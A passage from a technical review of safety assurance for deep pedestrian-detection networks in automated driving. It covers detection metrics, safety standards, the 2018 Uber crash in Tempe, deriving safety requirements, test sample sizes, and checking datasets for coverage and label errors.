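# Methods for making deep perception networks safer in automated driving

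## Perception networks in vehicles and the ways they fail

An automated vehicle needs a description of its surroundings before it can decide how to drive. A perception network is a deep neural network that produces this description from sensor data, including where pedestrians and other vehicles are, which surface is free road, and what a road sign means. The data include pixel values from cameras, distances and speeds from radar echoes, and points measured by lidar, a laser scanner. Networks have replaced hand-written rules for this task because the rules perform badly. However, networks also fail in ways that established checks on vehicle software tend to miss. Methods for finding, reducing and containing these failures draw on both machine learning and safety engineering.

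In this example, a pedestrian detector watches the road through one forward-facing camera, and the car brakes when the detector reports a person in its path. All numbers for this example detector are illustrative. The car drives through a city at 50 km/h and the detector processes 20 images a second, so the car moves 0.7 m between images. If the system needs half a second to respond and the car then slows at 7 m/s², it stops after about 21 m. If the detector first reports a pedestrian at 15 m, the car hits them at a little over 30 km/h, no matter how accurate the report is.

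### From pixels to braking

The example detector performs object detection, which means it outputs a list of boxes for each image. Each box has four coordinates, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the software discards boxes below a chosen confidence. In semantic segmentation, the network assigns a class to each pixel, so a person appears as a patch of "pedestrian" pixels against "road" or "building" pixels. Hüger (2021), in *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, lists further variants that a German research consortium built to perceive pedestrians, including instance segmentation, which separates one person's pixels from another's, and three-dimensional boxes.

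Engineers do not program the detector's response to a pedestrian. They collect images, have people draw the correct boxes, and let an optimisation procedure adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until predictions and labels agree. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, describe the usual recipe. Given an image x, the network computes a probability p(y | x) for each possible answer y. Training then minimises the negative log-likelihood over all labelled examples,

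L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

in many small steps, each of which uses only some of the data. A pedestrian to whom the network gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss, and one to whom it gives 0.1 adds 2.30. Detectors add a term for the position of the box.

Willers and colleagues stress that the network learns correlations between pixels and boxes from this training, with no grasp of meaning or cause. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that the standard loss also does not distinguish dangerous confusions from harmless ones, although mistaking a person for road is far worse than mistaking a bus for a truck.

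In the sense-plan-act chain that Hüger sketches, the boxes enter a model of the surroundings together with detected lanes, maps and the car's own position. Further software predicts what each road user will do, plans a trajectory and passes it to a controller. A tracker usually links the boxes from successive images, so missing an object in one image often does no harm. A box that keeps appearing and vanishing, or changing its class, is harder for the later stages to handle.

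Many newer systems lack this division. One large network learns the whole path from sensor data to driving, and may produce a box around a pedestrian only as a by-product. Such a network can fail for the same reasons, but the engineer has no separate pedestrian detector to test, which changes the evidence available for a safety argument.

### Measuring a detector

To count a detector's errors, evaluators usually compare each predicted box with the box a person drew and accept it as correct if the two overlap enough, often with an intersection over union of at least 0.5.

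| Measure | Definition | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Area that both boxes share, divided by the area they cover together | Two boxes of 40 × 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 10: 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.60 |
| Precision | Share of the predicted boxes that are hits | 180 hits among 190 boxes: 95% |
| Recall | Share of the labelled pedestrians that the detector finds | 180 of 200 pedestrians: 90% |
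| Miss rate | 1 minus recall | 20 of 200 pedestrians: 10% |
| Mean IoU | For segmentation: IoU of the pixels in each class, averaged over the classes | Road 0.95, vehicle 0.85, pedestrian 0.60: mean 0.80 |

Precision and recall trade off against each other. If the engineers lower the confidence at which the example detector reports a pedestrian, it misses fewer people, but the vehicle brakes more often for shadows and litter bins. Unnecessary hard braking can injure people in the car behind.

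By itself, the miss rate per image is a poor guide to how often the car fails to brake, because the car takes several images of each pedestrian. At a miss rate of 10%, five misses in a row would happen once in 100,000 times if misses were independent. But they are not independent, because a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge is hard to detect in all five images.

Averages can also hide how much individual errors matter for safety. The mean IoU of 0.80 in the table looks good, but the class that matters most for braking has the lowest score. Averages can also make a detector look worse than it is. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car at 30 km/h that overlooks a pedestrian 500 m away, which the statistics count the same as a miss directly in front of the bumper.

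### Why ordinary assurance fits badly

In conventional safety engineering, engineers specify what the software must do, then review and test it against that specification. Both steps are difficult for deep perception networks.

Nobody can write a complete specification of "pedestrian". Defining one as an upright figure with two legs leaves out a wheelchair user, a child in a carnival costume and a man whose head alone shows above a parked car. Engineers can and should list weather, road types and kinds of clothing, but Abrecht and colleagues note that the combinations become practically infinite at the level of pixels. This is also why engineers use a network, since a conventional program would do if someone could write down the rules.

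A reviewer can check what each line of a conventional braking function does, but no one can review the detector this way, because its behavior depends on millions of weights, none of which means anything by itself. Testing only partly makes up for this, because two networks can reach the same score on the same test images and still have quite different hidden weaknesses, a problem that Abrecht and colleagues discuss as underspecification.

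*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) describes two standards that cover different hazards. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when a fault-free system performs insufficiently for the situation or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways.

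A detector that runs exactly as built but overlooks a pedestrian falls under ISO 21448. ISO 26262 still applies to the computer it runs on, and Salay and colleagues found in 2017 that machine learning could satisfy a large part of that standard. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* summarizes the serious obstacles they also listed: learned components have their own failure modes, training data are incomplete by definition, a black box is hard to break down hierarchically as the standard requires, and some of the prescribed techniques make sense only for ordinary program code.

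### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s summary of its investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, describes a dry road under street lighting. According to the NTSB's full report, the driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

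The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds the lidar detected her, and the label changed to "other", meaning an unknown object. At 4.2 seconds it changed back to "vehicle", and between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds it alternated between "vehicle" and "other". It then changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "other" at 1.5 seconds and "bicycle" again at 1.2 seconds, but never to "pedestrian".

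The changes of class mattered at least as much as the wrong labels. Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's class changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object and predicted that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. The designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

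The system did not detect an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h with little more than 20 m to go. Stopping at the system's braking limit of 7 m/s² would have taken about 27 m, even if the brakes had reached full force at once. Uber had also built in a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms, and the system was not designed to brake fully to soften a crash that it could not prevent. The safety driver, who was supposed to step in, had spent five of the last six seconds looking down.

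Perception was only part of the failure. Path prediction, the braking rules and human supervision each removed a chance to stop. In the NTSB's timeline, the labels all come from radar and lidar, not from a camera. But the prediction and braking software worked, as designed, from an unstable description of the scene, which is why the case belongs under SOTIF. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact, though this is the company's own figure for a scene it already knew.

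### Concerns, mechanisms and metrics

The same missing box can have several causes, each with its own remedy, so fixing errors one at a time is of limited use. Willers and colleagues, all at the supplier Bosch, therefore started from the causes. They called them safety concerns, meaning underlying issues that can make the system unsafe or make its safety hard to judge. Abrecht and colleagues, also at Bosch, fit safety concerns into the chain of cause and effect in ISO 21448. For the example detector, the chain might start with training images that contain hardly any people pushing bicycles, which is the safety concern. The trained network then recognises such people poorly, a functional insufficiency that may go unnoticed for months. One night a man pushes a bicycle across the road (the triggering condition), the box fails to appear (the output insufficiency), and the car does not brake.

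A perception error can be harmless, for example if the network mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist but the car brakes for both. How much a safety concern about the network matters therefore depends on the rest of the vehicle, and nobody can judge it by examining the network alone.

The broadest survey of remedies is *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), written by 41 authors from 16 companies, universities and institutes, most of them German. It defines a safety mechanism as any method that addresses one or more safety concerns in a feasible way, and a safety metric as a measurement of how well the mechanism does so. The book version (Houben and colleagues, 2022) defines a safety concern more strictly, as a property that rules out deployment because no argument or experiment can help to assess the remaining risk.

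Hüger uses brittleness, the tendency of a network's output to change sharply when its input changes a little, to show how a safety requirement connects to a metric, a mechanism and evidence. The requirement is for the detector to keep working under disturbances reasonably expected in its operational design domain (ODD), the road, speed, weather and light conditions in which the system is specified to drive. The metric is the detector's performance on corrupted images. One mechanism is AugMix, which trains the network on blends of altered images. Engineers then test the network on 14 kinds of corruption that were absent from its training. Only the measured improvement counts as evidence, not the team's use of a well-known method.

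The survey came out of KI Absicherung ("AI assurance"), a project that ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with pedestrian detection as its test case. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* puts the budget at €41 million, of which the German government paid €19.2 million. Volkswagen led the 24 partners, with the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS as its deputy. The partners included Audi, BMW and Opel, and the suppliers Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF. The project started from the problem that existing safeguarding processes "cannot easily be transferred to machine learning methods", as fortiss' *KI Absicherung* puts it. The partners developed and evaluated about 80 mechanisms, and Hüger describes how each method developer worked with a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy" from the other disciplines. *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions*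 (Mock, 2021) presents the overall framework, an assurance case that starts from the risks and rests on evidence. Fraunhofer IAIS speaks of an industry consensus on the method, and the partners also took their results into the work on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. The firms in this consensus want to sell such systems, which doesn't count against the methods but is a reason to look at what others have measured.

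Houben and colleagues sort the methods into nine groups: dataset optimisation, robust training, adversarial attacks and defences, interpretability, uncertainty, aggregation (combining several networks or successive images), verification, network architecture, and compression. In 2021, the evidence for some of these methods was limited in the areas that mattered most. Researchers had tested how pruning affects robustness mostly on image classification, where a network gives one label to a whole picture, and had hardly studied how to recognise unfamiliar inputs in object detection.

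The survey concludes that neither the methods nor future extensions of them will make a system safe on their own, because nobody can fully quantify the real world in which the system operates. Safety also requires practical experience with the methods, a tight safety argument built from the evidence they yield, and tests of that argument in varied situations.

A successor project has taken up part of that work. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a programme running from March 2025 to February 2028, with €34.5 million and again 24 partners, now including Mercedes-Benz, Porsche and Germany's federal highway research institute. The programme still focuses on pedestrian detection, in three increasingly complex use cases, and its safety argument is meant to cover the network's whole life, including monitoring on the road.

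The list of concerns has grown in the meantime. Abrecht and colleagues refined the original nine into fourteen, Schwalbe counts a lack of computing efficiency among them, and *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) makes the idea the basis of a wider assurance method. The main concerns pair up with engineering tasks roughly like this:

| Safety concern | Task that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Incomplete description of the ODD; metrics that ignore what matters for braking | Setting safety requirements |
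| Wrong labels, biased or missing data, overlap between training and test images | Specifying and checking the data |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Finding corner cases |
| Brittleness in rain, blur or noise; mismatch between training data and place of use | Robust training and domain generalisation |
| Brittleness under deliberate manipulation | Adversarial defences |
| Too much memory, power or time per image | Pruning and quantisation |
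| Incomprehensible behaviour | Explaining what the network responds to |
| Unreliable confidence | Uncertainty estimates, redundancy and runtime monitors |
| Weaknesses that average test scores leave hidden | Systematic testing and formal verification |
| A world that changes after training | Monitoring and updates after release |

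## Setting safety requirements for the network

A safety requirement for a perception network states how well the network must perform, and under which conditions, for the vehicle to be acceptably safe. Engineers derive it from the top down. They describe the operational design domain (ODD), identify the hazards in it, decide what the vehicle must do, and then work out what the network must deliver. Few such derivations are public. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveyed the field and found little work that systematically links requirements for the network to requirements for the vehicle.

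### From the street to the detector

For the example detector, the ODD might be city streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h, in daylight or under street lighting, on dry or wet roads, without snow or fog. Excluding fog makes the network's task easier, but the vehicle must then detect fog and end automated driving.

The main hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how ISO 26262 rates hazards by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. Failing to brake for a pedestrian gets the strictest level, D, because the collision may kill (S3), the situation arises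 constantly in a city (E4), and no driver is watching (C3).

That rating covers malfunctions. For cases where a detector works as built but still misses a person, engineers follow ISO 21448 and set an acceptance criterion, such as that the automated car poses no more risk than a competent human driver. They then break it down into measurable targets for each class of scenario. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm warn that some teams skip this step for components rated QM, even though these components can contribute to harm without malfunctioning.

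Suppose a team accepts one failure to brake for a pedestrian every 10 million km, and the car needs to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 km. The car may then fail in one of 10,000 such encounters. For simplicity, this example gives the detector the whole allowance. In a real project, the detector would have to share it with the tracker, the planner and the brakes.

The detection range follows from the stopping distance. At a speed v of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), with a delay t of 0.5 s and braking a of 8 m/s², slightly harder than the 7 m/s² assumed earlier, the car needs

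d = v·t + v² / (2a) = 7 m + 12 m = 19 m.

If the team requires detection from 40 m, the car has 21 m, or about 1.5 s, to notice the person. If the braking software uses every second camera image, or 10 frames a second, it gets 15 frames in that time. On a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 26 m to stop, which leaves time for only about 10 frames.

Some collisions cannot be prevented by improving the detector. If a child steps out from behind a van 15 m ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop in time even if the network detects the child in the first frame, but it could stop from 43 km/h. The solution is to require the planner to slow down beside parked vehicles. The team will identify this requirement only if it calculates stopping distances for the whole vehicle.

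*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) says that a perception requirement should contain a detection range for each scenario, with limits on uncertainty and timing. It also lists features that affect how hard a pedestrian is to see, such as lighting, clothing and occlusion.

### Two published derivations

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start from the rule that the car shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. Their ODD is UK roads in daylight, and they assume that nobody crosses elsewhere. For a car travelling at 60 km/h, they derive three requirements: detect pedestrians on or near the crossing at 50 m, miss each one in at most one frame in five, and place them within 50 cm of their true position. They justify the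 50 m by assuming comfortable braking at about 20 km/h per second. Braking at that rate takes 25 m, so the remaining 25 m has to cover response time and margin.

They then trained a network on a public dataset and measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over a range of permitted false alarms. The rate was 29% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Among people 100 to 200 pixels tall, it rose from 8% for those in full view to 26% for those more than three-quarters hidden. They did not test the one-in-five requirement, which matters most for braking, because they had no processing chain that could produce the evidence.

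In January 2025, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a fuller example to show how engineers might apply ISO/PAS 8800. The example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), derives requirements for a stop-sign detector, starting with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs in that distance gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the decision software determine how many frames must contain a detection, and the braking distance determines how early the detections must occur.

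| Label | Requirement in the BSI use case |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames in which a sign stands within 80 m |
| SR2 | Where there is no stop sign, "not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" |
| SR3 | Place stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position |
| MLR1 | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
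| MLR2 | Keep to MLR1 across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign |

The order of steps is a good example to follow, but the document gives no figure for the permissible misses and no calculation that leads from them to 95%. SR2 could mean either that the detector must report no sign in more than 99% of frames without one, or that it must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence, which would be a very weak requirement.

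MLR1 replaces three separate limits with one score. Hawkins notes that engineers must justify this by showing that boxes that overlap too little with the true box also breach the 1.2 m limit. For safety, they need to show the converse, that every sign placed more than 1.2 m off fails the overlap test. Even then, good precision can offset missed signs in the combined score.

### Misses that come together

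A per-frame limit, such as the 95% in SR1, is not enough to predict how often the car will fail over a whole encounter. Suppose the example detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If misses were independent, the chance of missing all 15 frames between 40 m and 19 m would be 0.1¹⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, and the car would almost never fail.

Misses in successive frames are not independent, because the same coat, shadow or parked car hides the person in frame after frame. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in 90% of frames and the rest in 9.2% of frames. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the chance of missing a pedestrian in all 15 frames is now at least 0.01 × 0.9¹⁵, or about 1 in 500. This is 20 times the allowance of 1 in 10,000.

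*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a simulated pedestrian braking system, reports 191 misses in almost 140,000 test images. Of these misses, 169 were clustered in the 778 images with partly hidden pedestrians.

The team therefore needs a per-encounter requirement as well as a per-frame one. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template with slots for the context, the metric, its threshold, the number of inputs, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. For the example detector, it might read: on dry, lit city streets at up to 50 km/h, the detector shall report a pedestrian in the car's path in at least three of five successive frames before the distance falls to 19 m, and shall fail to do so in no more than 1 in 10,000 encounters, with 95% confidence. The per-frame limit is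 still useful for comparing versions of the network because engineers can measure it quickly.

### Weighting errors by their danger

Researchers compare most published detectors by average precision, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold is lowered. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this over the classes. Both scores cover all thresholds, but the car uses only one. They also give near and distant pedestrians equal weight.

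One remedy is to give each object i a weight wᵢ that reflects the danger of missing it:

weighted recall = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where dᵢ is 1 if the detector found the object and 0 if it did not. Take four pedestrians at 10, 20, 40 and 80 m and let the weight be 1 divided by the distance. A detector that misses only the farthest scores 93%, and one that misses only the nearest scores 47%. Ordinary recall is 75% for both.

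Distance is a crude weight, because a person 10 m away on the pavement may be in no danger. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) therefore also uses the object's trajectory and the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap closes. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) computes recall separately for objects that pose an imminent risk of collision instead of using weights, which makes the result easier to turn into a requirement.

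Other metrics measure how an error would affect the driving. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) first checks whether a collision is physically possible and then measures how hard the car would have to brake or swerve because of the error. Planner-centric metrics run the planning software once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then measure how far the two paths diverge.

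These choices can change how a detector is judged. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports a safety score that penalises missed objects in zones where there is a risk of collision. In its results, a precision of 0.50 corresponds to a safety score of 0.47, while a precision of 0.43 corresponds to a score of only 0.19.

Few studies have tested whether safety metrics predict crashes any better than standard metrics. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared detectors' scores on several metrics with how well a simulated car drove using each detector. The nuScenes benchmark score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, orientation and speed, tracked driving performance better than average precision alone, although neither takes distance into account. The study also advised against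 relying only on planner-centric metrics. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compared the metric from *USC* (2022) with collision rates in simulation. This metric penalises boxes that don't cover the whole object, since a car may drive into the part the box leaves out.

A weighted score can help a team choose between two networks. It cannot replace the limit per encounter, because it is still an average and the team can raise it by improving on easy cases.

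### How many encounters a test needs

If the detector fails in a share p of encounters, the chance that it passes n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A test of n encounters without a failure therefore bounds the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 encounters with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

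At one encounter per 1,000 km, 30,000 encounters require 30 million km of driving. Recording more frames of the same people does not shorten the test, because 450,000 frames of 1,000 people provide roughly 1,000 independent trials, which support a limit of only 3 in 1,000.

The bound also applies only to the mix of people in the test. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user, the flawless test contains about 30 such encounters, which bounds the failure rate for wheelchair users at only about 10%. A separate limit for this group requires a separate sample of encounters, which the team will have to stage or seek out.

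### Perception error models

Teams cannot drive 30 million km after every change to the network, so they run much of the test in simulation. They can feed rendered camera images to the detector, but this takes a lot of computing, and the network may not respond to rendered people as it does to real ones. A perception error model removes the need for images. It adds errors E to the simulator's true scene W to produce a perceived scene W + E, in which some pedestrians are missing, some boxes are out of place and some objects do not exist. The braking software acts on the perceived scene, while the simulator checks for collisions in the true one.

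To build such a model, engineers run the detector on labelled recordings and measure how its errors depend on distance, position, size and occlusion. They also have to model how errors persist from frame to frame. In a simple model with two states, "found" and "missed", suppose the detector misses 10% of frames on average and a miss is followed by another miss 90% of the time. The chance of 15 misses in a row is then 0.1 × 0.9¹⁴, or about 2.3%. If each miss were instead drawn independently at the same average rate, the simulated car would brake perfectly for millions of encounters.

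Engineers can also work backwards, raising the error rates until the simulated car hits more pedestrians than the acceptance criterion allows. The highest rates that still meet the criterion become the requirement. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) lists this kind of simulation and review by domain experts among the most common ways to validate a requirement. Simulation catches problems that detection scores miss. In the CARLA driving simulator, for example, researchers have constructed perception errors that score well on standard metrics but still make the planner fail. However, the error model includes only the errors in its recordings. If they contain no wheelchair users, the simulation will not reproduce the specific reasons the real detector might miss one.

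### How requirements go wrong

A safety threshold should be based on what the vehicle needs rather than on what the network already achieves. The lane-detection example from Shahbeigi and colleagues shows how the network's existing performance can influence even a careful derivation. They start from a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and conclude that the estimate of the car's lateral position must not be off by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames. Under a cautious model of how errors persist, this requires an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then set the requirement at 0.889, citing safeguards elsewhere in the system and "offline validation results". The lower requirement allows about four times as many wrong frames. Safeguards elsewhere may justify some of the reduction, but the paper gives no calculation, and validation results are not a reason to lower a safety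 requirement.

A requirement's meaning can also change when it is translated into a requirement for the network. The same study turns the 0.66 m limit into a limit of "0.66 m" on the mean squared error of the detected lanes. But squared error is measured in m², and the average can stay within the limit even when single errors far exceed it.

Projects also copy thresholds from earlier work. AMLAS uses 93% accuracy in an example of how to word a requirement, and the SMIRK team adopted that figure for its own system before checking it in tests. SMIRK also required that 99% of five-frame sequences contain no more than one miss, but its table of test criteria lists 97%, and the complete system reached 97.7%. An assessor who compares the result only with the table will not see that it falls short of the 99% requirement.

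ODD terms are hard to apply when nobody can measure them. The BSI use case grades rain and fog as "none, low, med, high", without units, so two testers may classify the same image differently, and a car in heavy rain cannot tell whether it is still within its ODD. The fog test used artificial haze, and the chosen network kept its required score up to a haze level of 0.5, which nobody can compare with a weather report. "Visibility of at least 150 m" would be a better entry, because a tester can check it on the road and the car can try to estimate it while driving.

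## Specifying and checking the training and test data

An ODD entry such as "visibility of at least 150 m" affects the data as well as the network. If the training images contain no pedestrians in light mist, the network may never learn to find them, and if the test images contain none either, testing will not reveal the problem. Engineers therefore treat the dataset as a safety-relevant product with its own requirements and tests. They usually divide it into a training set for fitting the network's weights, a development set for choosing between versions, and a test set for the final measurement.

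### Requirements for a dataset

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-stage dataset lifecycle based on ISO/PAS 8800. A team writes requirements for the dataset, designs it, collects and labels the data, verifies the result against the requirements, validates that it suits its purpose, and maintains it as the world changes. Verification alone is not enough, because a dataset with no wheelchair users will pass if the requirements omit them.

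The standard also names nine properties that a dataset should have. The examples below apply them to the example detector.

| Property | Meaning | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labels follow a specification and have a known error rate | Boxes cut off people's feet, so the car misjudges their distance |
| Completeness | The data cover the ODD and all metadata are present | No images show people close to the car at night |
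| Correctness | The data match the real phenomenon | Rigid mannequins stand in for running children |
| Independence | No information leaks between training and test data | The same woman crosses the same street in both sets |
| Integrity | Storage and processing leave the data intact | A conversion error shifts every box by one frame |
| Representativeness | The mix of data fits the intended use | Most images come from sunny suburbs, but the car will drive in a rainy city centre |
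| Temporality | The team accounts for ageing data | The images predate electric scooters |
| Traceability | The team can reconstruct how it used the data | Nobody knows which labels trained the released version |
| Verifiability | An objective check is possible | The requirement asks for "enough" children |

Abbaspour and colleagues looked for evidence of these properties in the publications behind three widely used driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. All three document correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability well, but offer only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. They found no evidence of independence for nuScenes or Waymo. A team that builds its safety argument on public data has to supply the missing evidence itself.

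Their example requirements show how easily a checkable requirement can fail to serve its purpose. One sets a minimum of 2,200 frames for the test set, which the example detector's camera records in under two minutes. Another excludes labelled pedestrians who are more than 70% hidden. This keeps out ambiguous labels but also removes many of the people detectors miss most often. A more useful requirement for the example detector might specify 3,000 different pedestrians between 19 and 40 m away, at least 300 of them more than 70% hidden, from at least 100 separate drives.

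Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using established hazard analyses to find gaps in the requirements. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), reviewers apply guide words like "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset to identify possible faults, such as no night images, fewer children than planned or wrong bounding boxes. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to possible causes in the data.

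### Covering combinations of conditions

Suppose the team describes each scene by eight attributes, such as time of day, road surface, clothing and occlusion, with four possible values each. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 full combinations, far too many to stage. But eight attributes form only 28 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so there are 448 pairs of values to cover. Each scene covers 28 of them, for example "night" with "wet road" and "night" with "dark coat". The team therefore needs at least 16 scenes to cover every pair of values, and 32 well-chosen scenes are enough.

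Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues applied this method from software testing to vision data in their 2020 paper, *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*. They described a person crossing at an intersection by ten attributes, including fog, rain, shadows and contrast with the background. After they excluded impossible combinations, 9,216 remained, and 21 scenes were enough to cover all 321 pairs of attribute values. By comparison, 21 randomly chosen scenes missed about 28 pairs, and 50 missed about three. Ordinary data collection probably does worse, because fog, snow and children rarely appear equally often in real driving.

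They also measured the coverage of two public datasets. These lacked detailed metadata, so the team recorded only which kinds of object appeared in each image. The training images of Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, covered 89.8% of pairs and the validation images 82.9%. The larger AEV dataset from Audi reached 96.4%. Some of the gaps were harmless, such as those caused by labels that had the same value in every image, but the Cityscapes validation images contained no tunnels. The experiments did not test whether a detector fails more often on the missing pairs.

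Later work gives some reason to expect that it would. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) found on 12 general image benchmarks that networks perform worse as combinations of attributes become rarer in the data. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), which follows European aviation guidance, says the team should correct the overall mix of the data before counting combinations, because any data added in the correction will change the count.

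Pairwise coverage is based on the observation that many faults in conventional software come from one factor or from two acting together. Perception can also fail when three factors combine. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle, at night, away from a crosswalk, and a dataset could contain every pair of these conditions but no scene with all three. Covering every triple is still feasible, since the eight attributes give 3,584 triples, which require at least 64 scenes.

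A network can also fail on a combination of conditions that the data covers. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out that brittleness makes it difficult to draw conclusions about the whole ODD from sampled scenes, since a network that detects one person in a dark coat may miss the next. The team can use coverage to decide what data to collect, but not to estimate how often the detector will fail.

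*Towards Safer Cities* (2026) uses the search for gaps in the data to plan new recordings. It includes the sensor setup in the dataset's description, because a network trained on images from one camera position may do worse with another.

### Finding wrong labels

Annotators overlook people, draw boxes in the wrong place and choose the wrong class. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four public datasets and found that missing boxes were the most common error, mostly for small, partly hidden or crowded objects. For some kinds of object, annotators also tended to accept whatever class the labelling tool proposed.

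Missing boxes distort both training and testing. The training loss penalises the network for finding unlabelled people, and the miss rate measured in testing leaves them out. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in the test images and annotators label 920 of them. The example detector finds 828 of the labelled people and 20 of the other 80. Its measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate is about 15%.

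| Dataset and objects counted | Missing boxes | Misplaced boxes | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, clear objects at least 40 pixels high | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, clear objects at least 40 pixels high | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |

The percentages, from Penquitt and colleagues, are relative to the number of original labels. KITTI's 57.4% is high partly because it includes regions that the dataset's creators had deliberately marked "don't care". The stricter count is fairer to the annotators, but it can leave out people the car would need to brake for. With an illustrative focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7 m adult 40 m away appears 43 pixels high, and a 1.1 m child only 28.

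The new labels changed the detectors' scores considerably but left their ranking largely the same. Imperfect labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between two networks, but not for showing that a network meets an absolute limit.

Relabelling everything is slow, so engineers use a trained detector to find likely label errors. They run it on the labelled images and compare its boxes with the labels. A confident "pedestrian" box that overlaps no label probably marks someone the annotators overlooked. Another method ranks labels by their loss, which is high where the network's prediction differs strongly from the label. People then check the most suspicious cases. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) found 96 errors in KITTI with the loss method, at a precision of 47.5%, so people checked about two candidates for each real error.

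*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) measured how many label errors automatic detection methods miss. Several people searched every KITTI training image for pedestrians, and at least 11 people judged each box. At least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and even the best automatic methods missed up to 66% of the errors. A search that starts from the detector's boxes cannot reveal a person whom both the annotators and the detector overlooked, which is a serious weakness for safety. The team should therefore have people search at least a random sample of test images from scratch.

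### Choosing which images to label

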